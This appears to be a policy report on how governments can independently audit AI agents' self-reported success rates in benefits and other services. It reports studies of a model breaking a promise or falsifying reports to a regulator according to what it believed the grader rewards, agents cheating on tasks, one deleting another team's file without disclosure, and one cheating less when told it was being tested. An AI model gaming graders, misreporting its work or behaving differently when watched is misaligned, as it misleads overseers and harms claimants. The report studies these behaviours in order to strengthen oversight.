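Grader gap = share using single marks when the grader prefers them − share using single marks when the grader prefers double ones

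The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users. The researchers repeated the test with two other features of coding style. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented EU law.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed little, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was strong on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

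The second part of the study is closer to self-grading. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A similar gap appeared when the models could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The late version could be honest or dishonest depending on what it expected the grader to reward, just as the Gujarat auditors' readings depended on who had hired them. Incompetence can't explain the difference between 87% and 9%, because both copies came from the same model and faced the same task.

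In a reasonable test of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a particular party and checked whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, although a model trained to please users still seemed to favour the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The study shows what reinforcement learning did to one older model before any safety training, a version that a government would not buy. The effect may also not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much less extensive than o3's, but it is the only outside attempt to replicate the result so far.

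Some newer models show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of it, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

Reward-seeking may become more common as training becomes more varied. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. An agent that trains only on refunds can learn which phrases get a refund report approved. If it trains on a thousand kinds of work, a trick like that helps with only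 one of them, but working out what the grader rewards helps with them all. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. An agent for general office work would presumably have had very varied training.

### Cheating rates differ widely

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

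The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
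| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so whether an AI system can be trusted not to cheat depends on the system. Knowing its developer is not enough to tell, since Google's models range from 8% to 63%.

A low score on one test may also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two models on a different set of tasks and found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan rates them equally. On one task that tempted it to cheat, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). In some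 runs that first looked honest, Fable 5.2 had misstated the numbers in its own code. If these findings are right, a model could do well on a test it recognises and worse in a benefits office, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

### Error, habit and honesty training

Many false reports probably have nothing to do with reward-seeking. Some are simple errors, as when some agents in the file-copying experiment mistook the size of a folder for the size of a file. Others may be habits left over from training, such as ending every task with "successfully completed". A reader commenting on *Models don't get reward*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a trained model may not be trying to maximise anything, and that if it is, it need not be maximising reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some related motives are at least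 as plausible as a wish for reward on the current task.

The effect of instructions on cheating is ambiguous evidence about whether models seek reward. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models cheated in 33% of their attempts at a set of cybersecurity challenges. Strict instructions reduced this to 8.5%, which suggests that much of the cheating was careless or that the models had misunderstood what they were allowed to do. But the strictest prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, and a reward-seeking model would respond to that warning too. Four models cheated more after the instructions. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it.

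How an agency should check an AI system's reports depends on whether the system inflates its figures out of habit or to gain reward. A habit will probably inflate the figures by a similar amount every month, so an occasional outside check could show how much to subtract. A reward-seeking agent might report accurately when it has reason to think somebody is checking and less accurately the rest of the time, in which case an announced audit would find nothing wrong.

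Honesty training may help with both problems. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. The training worked on one open model, which also improved on tests in areas it had not trained on, but the effect was much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

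Højmark and colleagues warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, that punishing bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward, without changing what it pursues. But their results offer some hope, because the late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If developers reliably reward models for admitting failure, even a reward-seeking agent should admit it in situations that resemble its training, though this is less certain for work that no grader ever looked at.

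So most agents do not benefit from reporting a good grade, but there is fairly good evidence that training can leave a model inclined to report whatever it expects a grader to reward. Nobody has shown how common or strong this inclination is in the models that governments use.

### The vendor and the agency

The companies and officials around the agent can gain from a good grade. Suppose the housing agency pays its vendor £20 for each correctly decided claim and relies on the agent's own count. If the agent reports that it decided 98.5% of 10,000 monthly claims correctly when the true rate is 94%, the vendor bills £197,000 a month instead of £188,000. The inflated grade earns the vendor an extra £108,000 a year and also helps it renew the contract and win others.

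The vendor can benefit from inflated self-grades without asking the agent to lie. It might try five versions of the agent's instructions, all of which get 94% of claims right but produce self-grades between 95% and 98.5%. An engineer who keeps the version with the highest self-grade has chosen the most lenient grader, perhaps without realising it. This is the same kind of selection that happens in training, except that a person does it.

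Fixed fees would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because the vendor would still want to keep the contract. The vendor also has a reputation to protect, and a penalty can deter it because it certainly minds losing money, whereas the agent may not. How much these reasons to be honest matter depends on how likely someone is to find the error, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat.

The same problem exists before the agency signs a contract. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA. Gray Swan's comparison is useful partly because a company other than the developer wrote and ran the test.

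The agency pays for every claim that the agent wrongly counts as correct, but the officials who chose the agent don't pay the £108,000 themselves and may have little reason to challenge its grade. They may have promised savings to a minister and moved caseworkers to other jobs, and if an audit finds 600 wrong decisions a month, they have to reopen cases, pay arrears and explain the failure. In the United Arab Emirates, ministers will be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI, which gives them little reason to look for evidence that it works badly.

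Some people in government have reasons to look for bad news. A finance ministry may want to find overpayments, an opposition party may want to find failures, and an agency asking for more staff may even prefer a bad figure. Their scrutiny helps the public only if they can get the evidence, which the vendor and the agency usually hold.

These interests would remain even if the agent were perfectly honest. Suppose the housing agent reports that 94% of its decisions were correct and that it is unsure about another 1,000 claims it has not decided. The vendor can still leave the undecided claims off its dashboard, and the agency can publish the number of decisions per day instead of the accuracy rate. At the Social Security Administration, officials chose how to count callbacks, and the phone system only supplied the data.

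## Separating who delivers, who measures and who audits

Producing a figure like the housing agent's 98.5% involves six tasks: choosing the measure, collecting the data, selecting the cases to check, judging them, paying the auditor and publishing the result. An agency can give any of these tasks to someone other than the agent while the agent goes on deciding claims, and it doesn't have to separate all six at once.

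### Choosing the measure

Organisations that choose their own measures tend to choose ones they can meet. US federal agencies have had to set goals and report on them since 1993, and *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how some learned to pass their own tests. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, reported that its system for identifying travellers and cargo as potential threats was over target on every measure, including uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. None of the measures covered accuracy, so turning away an innocent traveller would have counted as a success.

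Agencies can also loosen their targets. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 and took 218. It then set its goal for 2025 at 215.

To prevent this, a body outside the delivering agency, such as the finance ministry, can fix the measures before launch. In the British guidance *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink (2026) advise departments to finalise, time-stamp and archive their evaluation plans before they collect or analyse data. For important evaluations, departments should also publish the plan or deposit it with the Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office that scrutinises other departments' evaluations. Evaluators can change a plan that has become unworkable, but they must record the change and the reason. A fixed plan also protects analysts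 from pressure to change their methods when the results are unflattering.

The housing agency's measure should count every application received, so that the agent can't improve its score by returning hard claims as "incomplete". It should also count wrong refusals, because if it counted only overpayments, the agent could improve its score by refusing more people. The US Labor Department measures wrong refusals separately in unemployment insurance, where between 9% and 19% of refusals over the past ten years were improper, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the workers' rights group NELP.

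A vendor that knows what an auditor will score can still neglect everything else. One solution is to publish all the standards but hide which ones will be scored. The finance ministry could publish 20 standards for the service, and a statistician could draw five at random before each quarter, seal the list and open it when the quarter ends. Any given standard would have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being scored at least once in a year. Sealing the list in advance also shows that nobody picked the five standards to suit the results.

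Secret measures don't deny the vendor fair notice, because it knows every standard it must meet, though not which ones the auditor will score. Auditors in Gujarat similarly knew that back-checks would happen but not where. Britain's National Audit Office worked with four other countries' audit offices on a published list of questions for auditing machine learning, which it describes as "fair warning" to the bodies it audits. Publishing such a list doesn't require an auditor to reveal its sample.

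### Collecting the data

Separate software should write the agent's log, and the agent should not have permission to change it. One common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its text and the previous entry's code. Altering or deleting an old entry then changes every later code. If the auditor receives the latest code each night, neither the agent nor the vendor can alter or delete earlier entries without the auditor noticing.

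An auditor also needs to know when the vendor changed the system, since new instructions halfway through the month could make the agent's work better or worse. Experts convened by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, advised giving outside assessors test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code (*Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities*, 2021).

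A contract can prohibit independent measurement and audit. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company's licence that would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product. The two sides removed the clause in last-minute negotiations. Instructions issued in 2025 by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require federal AI contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation, but a later administration could withdraw them. Ho and colleagues suggest that Congress or OMB make "no testing" clauses unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

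A log can't show whether tenants got the right amount. To check that, the agency needs records from the tax authority and landlords. It can also text a random sample of claimants to ask what they received. Claimants need a phone number and a paper form that reach an ombudsman directly. If complaints go through the agent, it can misunderstand or close them, and the people it has treated worst may be missing from the data.

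Complaints and appeals are easy to misread, as a hypothetical trial in the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* unintentionally shows. Some officials use an AI system that flags possible fraud in grant applications, and others work without it. Each group assesses about 20,000 applications. The officials with AI reject 10% and the others 5%, and the share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups. The guidance takes the equal shares as a sign that the AI did not cause officials to reject more legitimate applications.

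But with twice as many rejections in the AI group, the same 5% overturn rate would mean 100 people had their rejections overturned, compared with 50 in the group without the AI. The guidance includes the caveat that appeals are only an indirect measure of wrong rejections, and the MiDAS case showed how few people may appeal. A better test would be to have independent officials redecide a random sample of rejected applications from both groups.

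Combining data from several agencies raises privacy concerns, which the UK government has dealt with before. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluating British policy, describes a study of a programme for troubled families. Local councils sent names and addresses to the national statistics office, which passed them to the departments that held other records on the same people. The departments sent back matched records without names, and the analysts saw only those. Negotiating the agreements to share the data took two years, so an agency that waits until launch to ask for tax records will probably have no outcome data when ministers first want results.

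### Selecting and judging the cases

A random sample is not enough if the organisation under review also judges the cases. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and also measure their own error rates. Together they review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture reviews about half of these again, according to FOX 5 NY's *FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits*. States used to earn federal bonuses for low error rates and risk penalties for high ones.

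The department's *SNAP QC Update* reports that in 2015 federal officials visited eight states, chosen because of risks in their data, and found biased procedures in all eight. Some states gave extra scrutiny to cases in which their reviewers had found errors, and reduced the errors before reporting them.

If a second review covers only the claims marked wrong, it can only lower the error rate, even when everyone is honest. Suppose reviewers check 400 claims and find 24 wrong, an error rate of 6%. A committee then re-examines only those 24 and decides that eight were acceptable, which lowers the rate to 4%. The committee may be right about all eight, but nobody has rechecked the 376 claims that the reviewers passed, and some of those are probably wrong too.

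The department's inspector general (USDA OIG) blamed a conflict of interest. States could report their true error rates and face a penalty, or explain errors away and collect a bonus. Harden, testifying to the Senate for the inspector general's office, said nobody could have confidence in the reported rate, which tended to be too low. The federal second review had not prevented this, probably because states had already worked on the cases before submitting them. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that three state agencies accused of falsifying their data to win bonuses settled with the Justice Department in fiscal 2017.

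The rules for unemployment insurance are stricter. Section 602.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations (1987) requires each state to have a quality control unit that is "independent of, and not accountable to" the units it evaluates. Section 792.35 similarly requires laboratories that test chemicals to separate quality assurance staff from the people running a study. Independence is not sufficient, though, since the unemployment rule already applied to Michigan when MiDAS was wrongly accusing people of fraud.

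For housing claims, the auditor should draw the sample from a register of all applications received, once the agent can no longer change its decisions. Caseworkers from another office should then decide each claim from the application and outside records, without seeing the agent's answer. The vendor should be able to contest any errors the caseworkers find. But whoever hears these challenges should also re-examine a random sample of the claims in which the caseworkers found no error, and adjust the error rate for any mistakes they missed.

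A caseworker can check an agent's decision by establishing what a tenant earned and how the law treats it, without knowing how the agent reached that decision. Examining the software itself takes technical knowledge that few caseworkers have. The National Audit Office says auditors who do this need to understand the principles of machine learning, common programming languages and cloud services. Some vendors will also argue that caseworkers know less than the system they are checking. If the agent is better at applying the law, some of its apparent errors will be the caseworkers' mistakes. A panel of experienced adjudicators could settle these disputes, and for questions of fact the agency can sometimes wait for better evidence, such as a tenant's income at the end of the tax year.

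### Paying the auditor

SNAP also shows how payment can corrupt a check. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that Wisconsin hired consultants to advise on its accuracy reviews and paid them only if the state won a bonus for lowering its error rate. The rate had been 7.38% the year before and fell sharply the year after. A consultant paid this way has little reason to report an error the state has missed.

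The housing agency can avoid this by paying auditors a flat fee from a central fund and letting a third party assign them, as in Gujarat. It should also bar auditors from side contracts with the agency or the vendor, like those in China, and set the fee high enough to make up for the business they lose.

Ho and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment when they suggest that agencies consider requiring AI vendors to hire outside evaluators. But the experiment supports outside evaluators only if someone other than the vendor chooses and pays them.

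Auditing costs money that agencies often don't set aside. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators, according to Ho and colleagues. A federal commission had recommended letting agencies spend a small fraction of their programme administration budgets on evaluation, but Congress left this out of the law it passed in 2018. HM Treasury sets no standard share for evaluation either.

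The cost of an audit looks manageable for the housing agency. Its vendor overbills it by £108,000 a year because the accuracy rate is inflated. If redeciding a claim costs £30, that money would pay for 300 checks a month, so an audit that corrected the bill would cover its own cost. Whether 300 checks are enough depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

Governments also have to decide what depends on the auditor's result. In unemployment insurance, federal officials may not use penalties or funding incentives to push states towards particular error rates (section 602.43 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 1987). This removes one reason to falsify the figures, but also one reason to reduce errors, which may help explain why wrong refusals have remained so common.

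In SNAP, by contrast, states will pay large penalties based on error rates calculated from data they collect themselves, under a law passed in July 2025 (*Reducing SNAP Error Rates*, 2026). Federal officials still audit the data, but they also did so when states were falsifying it. Before a government attaches money to a result, it should give the job of measuring that result to someone who doesn't stand to gain or lose from it.

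### Publishing the result

An agency that controls publication can delay a bad result or replace it with a better-looking measure, as the Social Security Administration did when it took callback times off its website. The auditor should therefore publish the full result on a date fixed in advance, and the minister should see it no more than a day earlier. The auditor also needs the right to withhold a figure it considers unreliable, as long as it explains why. After finding problems with the states' reviews in 2014, USDA suspended its annual SNAP error rate, which was better than publishing a number its own inspector general did not trust.

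Agencies need not publish every evaluation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American agency that advises the president, asked companies and researchers how to hold AI systems to account. Some industry groups warned that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish what they found (NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, 2024). The argument serves their interests, but it is probably correct. The housing agent's self-checks are most useful if the engineers who read them can admit faults freely, so the agency could keep the self-checks internal and publish the audit.

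Audits are also slow. Hiring an outside evaluator can take several months, according to HM Treasury, while the agent produces a figure overnight. The agency could publish the agent's figure every month, marked as unaudited, and correct it when the quarterly audit arrives. Readers would soon learn how much the agent's figures usually differ from the audited ones.

A delay before launch can also be worthwhile. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Colorado of generative AI that helped staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and work went better than in earlier periods. But the tool saved no time compared with a control group that worked without it over the same period. If the state had relied on satisfaction scores and a before-and-after comparison, it would have credited the tool with an improvement that had some other cause.

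### What official guidance leaves open

Most official guidance favours independent evaluation, but little of it prevents the delivering organisation from controlling the result.

HM Treasury revised the *Magenta Book* in May 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to its *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), the new material on AI covers the risks of using it in evaluation. Evaluators must disclose significant use of AI, check its output and take responsibility for the conclusions. These requirements rule out handing the evaluation over to a model, but the material covers AI as the evaluator's tool and doesn't address a system that produces the evidence about its own work. The OECD's *Policy evaluation* page has the same focus.

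The *Magenta Book* describes the use of independent evaluators as one way to gain credibility. It also recommends that the policy team formally own the evaluation and that, ideally, the people responsible for delivery sit on its steering group. Members of the delivery team may also help score bids from outside evaluators. HM Treasury wants officials to take part because they are more likely to use findings they helped to shape. This is good advice for an evaluation meant to improve a service, but it is risky when the purpose is to tell the public whether the service works, because the people under scrutiny then have a say in who examines them and how.

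The separate British guidance on AI services, last updated in July 2025, is strong on method, encouraging randomised trials, early planning and a clear baseline. But in one of its examples, the evaluators work closely with the delivery team to design the study and to collect and analyse the data.

American guidance is firmer about the need for independence. GAO asks how anyone can know an AI system is doing its job without independent mechanisms to verify it. NTIA concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. But GAO's framework only describes good practice for agencies and auditors, and it leaves agencies to define their own performance metrics. NTIA's list of what an audit should cover is also only a recommendation.

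OMB's binding instructions require federal agencies to have an independent reviewer look for gaps in the impact assessment of each high-impact AI system. But this reviewer works inside the agency and may report to the agency head who promised the savings. The instructions also protect an agency's right to share a vendor's test results "internally", which might not cover sharing them with an outside auditor. Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that it covers outside auditors too.

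Ho and colleagues argue that older laws on performance, evidence and procurement give agencies the authority to demand proper evaluation. They are probably right, but their own examples show that agencies seldom use this authority for AI. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications affecting people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentioned none of them. Procurement rules require a plan for monitoring the quality of a contractor's services but allow the contractor to write it. A federal evaluation office that had completed more than 120 studies since 2015 no longer exists.

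### The six tasks in one benefits service

The table shows how a government could divide six tasks for the housing service. The agent still decides the claims and checks its own work, but it is responsible for none of the six tasks.

| Task | Who holds it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Finance ministry | Publishes 20 standards before vendors bid; the statistics office secretly draws five each quarter |
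| Collecting the data | Statistics office | Combines protected logs with tax records, landlords' answers, claimants' replies and the ombudsman's complaints |
| Selecting the cases | Statistics office | Draws at random from all applications received, after the decisions are final |
| Judging the cases | Caseworkers from another agency | Decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer |
| Paying the auditor | Central audit fund | Pays a flat fee and bars auditors from working for the agency or vendor |
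| Publishing the result | National audit office | Releases the full result on a fixed date |

This arrangement would deal with all three problems with the housing agent's figure. The caseworkers would find the one-off payments that the agent had treated as monthly wages, unless they had learned the rule from the same faulty manual. They would have no reason to excuse the agent's mistakes. And the sample would include the applications the agent had returned without a decision.

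The government would still be auditing itself. The finance ministry may have approved the contract for its promised savings, and might prefer standards that emphasise cost. It would help if a parliamentary committee approved the 20 standards and claimants' organisations could propose some of them.

A small council could not involve this many institutions. It should probably start by having an outsider select and judge the cases, since SNAP's figures went wrong at that stage even though the samples were random and federal officials checked them. A neighbouring council could draw 100 claims a quarter from the register of applications and redecide them. The two councils should not audit each other, because each would have a reason to be lenient. Three or more councils could each audit the next in a circle, and a regional body could change the order every year.

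## How much independent checking is enough, and whether another AI can do it

The customer-service agent reported 9,205 successes out of 10,000 requests (92%) but completed only 8,500, so 705 of its reported successes were false. The agency can estimate the share of reported successes that are false by checking a few hundred cases.

Suppose an auditor picks 400 of the 9,205 reported successes at random and compares each with the database and the payment records. About 31 of them will probably be false (400 × 7.7%). The margin of error is:

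Margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

Here s is the false share in the sample and n is the number of cases checked. With s = 0.077 and n = 400, the margin is 0.026, so the auditor estimates the false share at 7.7%, plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. The factor 1.96 makes this a 95% range, meaning about 95 of every 100 audits like this would produce a range containing the true share.

The auditor can now correct the agent's figure:

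92% × (1 − 0.077) = 85%

Allowing for the margin of error, the true success rate is probably between 83% and 87%, so the agent's 92% is clearly too high. This range assumes that the 795 failures the agent reported were real. The auditor should also check a few of those, in case some of the requests went through.

A sample of 400 would be almost as precise for a million requests as for 10,000, so an auditor can check a much smaller share of a large service's requests. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks, so the auditor would need 1,600 to reduce it to 1.3 points.

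The housing agency could pay for 300 checks a month with the money it was losing to an inflated accuracy rate. These checks would find about 18 wrong decisions, an error rate of 6% give or take 2.7 points. That is precise enough to reject the agent's claim of 98.5% accuracy, but not to correct the vendor's bill, because the agency could only estimate the £9,000 monthly overpayment as somewhere between about £3,600 and £14,400. A year of checks would narrow the margin on the error rate to 0.8 points, so the agency should settle the bill annually.

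With a monthly sample of 300, the agency would also be slow to detect a decline. It might not notice if the error rate rose from 6% to 8%, because two months' results can differ by four points through chance alone.

### Errors too rare for a small sample

A sample that measures the average well can still miss the worst cases. Suppose that in 0.5% of reported successes the agent did something gravely wrong, such as paying a refund into a stranger's account. That is about 46 people a month. Each random check has a 99.5% chance of missing these cases, so the chance that 400 checks miss them all is:

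0.995⁴⁰⁰ = 13%

The auditor would need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The number needed rises quickly for rarer errors, as the table shows for a very large caseload.

| Share of cases gravely wrong | Chance that 400 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 300 |
| 0.5% | 13% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 67% | about 3,000 |

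By the same arithmetic, if n random checks find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If 400 checks find none, for example, as many as about one case in 133 could still contain a serious error.

An auditor who finds one error can't estimate the error rate precisely either. If 600 checks turn up a single misdirected refund, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 24,000 to almost one in 100.

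Concentrating on suspicious cases finds more errors, as it did with the claims the housing agent was least sure of. It can also give an accurate estimate of the overall error rate if the auditor samples the other cases too. Suppose a screening program marks 1,000 of the 9,205 reported successes as suspicious, and 300 of those are false, as are 405 of the other 8,205. If the auditor checks 200 random cases from each group, they will find about 60 false successes in the first and 10 in the second. Checking 400 cases drawn at random from all 9,205 would find about 31.

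The auditor has to scale up each group separately, which gives 300 false successes among the suspicious cases and about 410 among the rest, or 7.7% of the total. Adding the two samples together would give 17.5%, which is far too high because suspicious cases make up half of the checks but only a ninth of the caseload.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a set of preapproved treatments. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe oral medicines.

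Physicians check less as the pilot proceeds. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quoting the company, reports that two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third.

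Before each new stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. These conditions are sensible, but the numbers of patients are small. If physicians find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate could still be near 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, it could still be near 0.6%. A system that made a serious error in one case out of 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 cases without one.

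The first stage is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient, so an absence of adverse events partly reflects their work. The number of prescriptions they reject, and their reasons, are more informative. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases would be compatible with a true agreement rate of anywhere from 89% to 98%. The agreement rate also counts a minor disagreement about the strength of a cream the same as a dangerous mistake.

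In the third stage, a 10% sample gives each serious error a one-in-ten chance of being found. If the system issued 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten were seriously wrong, the sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of these errors, but not a case where the system mistook another condition for acne and the patient never complained.

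Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, mentions more than 10,000 cases tested in advance. A run of 10,000 cases without a serious error would bring the upper limit on the error rate down to about 0.03%. But that holds only if somebody found out what happened to the patients, which agreement between a clinician and the system can't establish.

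These limits may be acceptable for mild acne and creams, since a wrong prescription will rarely do serious harm, but they would be harder to accept for riskier treatments. Fadul hopes to include patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control.

Much of the evidence will come from Nolla. The company sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients and the outcomes it has observed, and Fadul is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring but allows it to give data without patients' names to state-vetted outside auditors, who could draw their own sample.

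An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, covers riskier medicines. Its AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2% for the first group and 0.3% for the second.

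The first five months of that pilot also show how hard it can be to define an error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When they disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. Because only disagreements got a second review, it could only improve the AI's result, as with the extra reviews of SNAP cases marked wrong.

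### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

A second AI model could read all 9,205 conversations overnight, which would remove the problem of small samples. But suppose this judge model never flags a real success and misses 60% of the false ones. It would find 282 of the 705 false successes, or 3.1% of the conversations. The agency would then lower its reported success rate from 92% to 89%, when the true rate is 85%. More reading couldn't improve the estimate, because the judge would already have read every conversation.

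But if the agency knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the result. Sensitivity is the share of false successes that the judge catches, here 40%. Specificity is the share of true successes that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways in which a case can end up flagged:

Observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

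The first part is the false successes that the judge caught, and the second is the real successes that it flagged by mistake. Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and also serves to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 282 false successes and 255 real ones, or 5.83% of the total. The correction recovers the true share:

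(0.0583 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 0.077

The agency needs to know both the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. If it knew only the sensitivity and assumed there were no false alarms, it would divide 5.83% by 0.40 and get 14.6%, almost twice the true figure.

The agency also has to measure both rates on cases that somebody has checked against ground truth, such as the payment records. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls these cases a calibration dataset. Suppose the agency saved money by letting a third model label them, and this model missed the same 60% of false successes as the judge. The missed cases would be labeled as real successes. The judge would then seem to have caught every false success, so its measured sensitivity would be 100% and the "corrected" share would still be 3.1%.

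Checking only the cases the judge flagged wouldn't work either, because it would show how many flags were wrong but not how many false successes the judge had passed.

### How many human checks the correction needs

The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. If the agency calibrates the judge on 400 random reported successes, only about 31 of them will be false, and it has to estimate the sensitivity from those 31. The estimate might be 40%, give or take 17 points. That uncertainty alone allows a corrected share of anywhere from about 5% to 14%, a wider range than the auditor would have got from the same 400 checks without the judge.

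One remedy is to add more known false successes to the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, 70 of them as similar. GPT-5.4 matched their labels on 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of the other 94 (97%). The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs.

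A judge this good would help an agency, but 94 cases would be too few to establish its specificity, which could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. In the 10,000-request example, where most reported successes are real, that uncertainty alone would allow the corrected share of false successes to be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. When errors are uncommon, even a small mistake in estimating the false-alarm rate can be larger than the error rate being measured, so the agency needs many confirmed successes as well as enough confirmed failures.

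The correction also becomes unstable if the judge is weak, because the denominator shrinks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than guessing. For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the denominator equals twice its AUROC minus one. None of the judges that Advani tested on customer-service conversations had an AUROC above 0.65, which would give a denominator of at most 0.3, so the correction would more than triple any error in the observed share.

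*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method called PPI++, which starts from the human checks and uses the judge only to adjust them:

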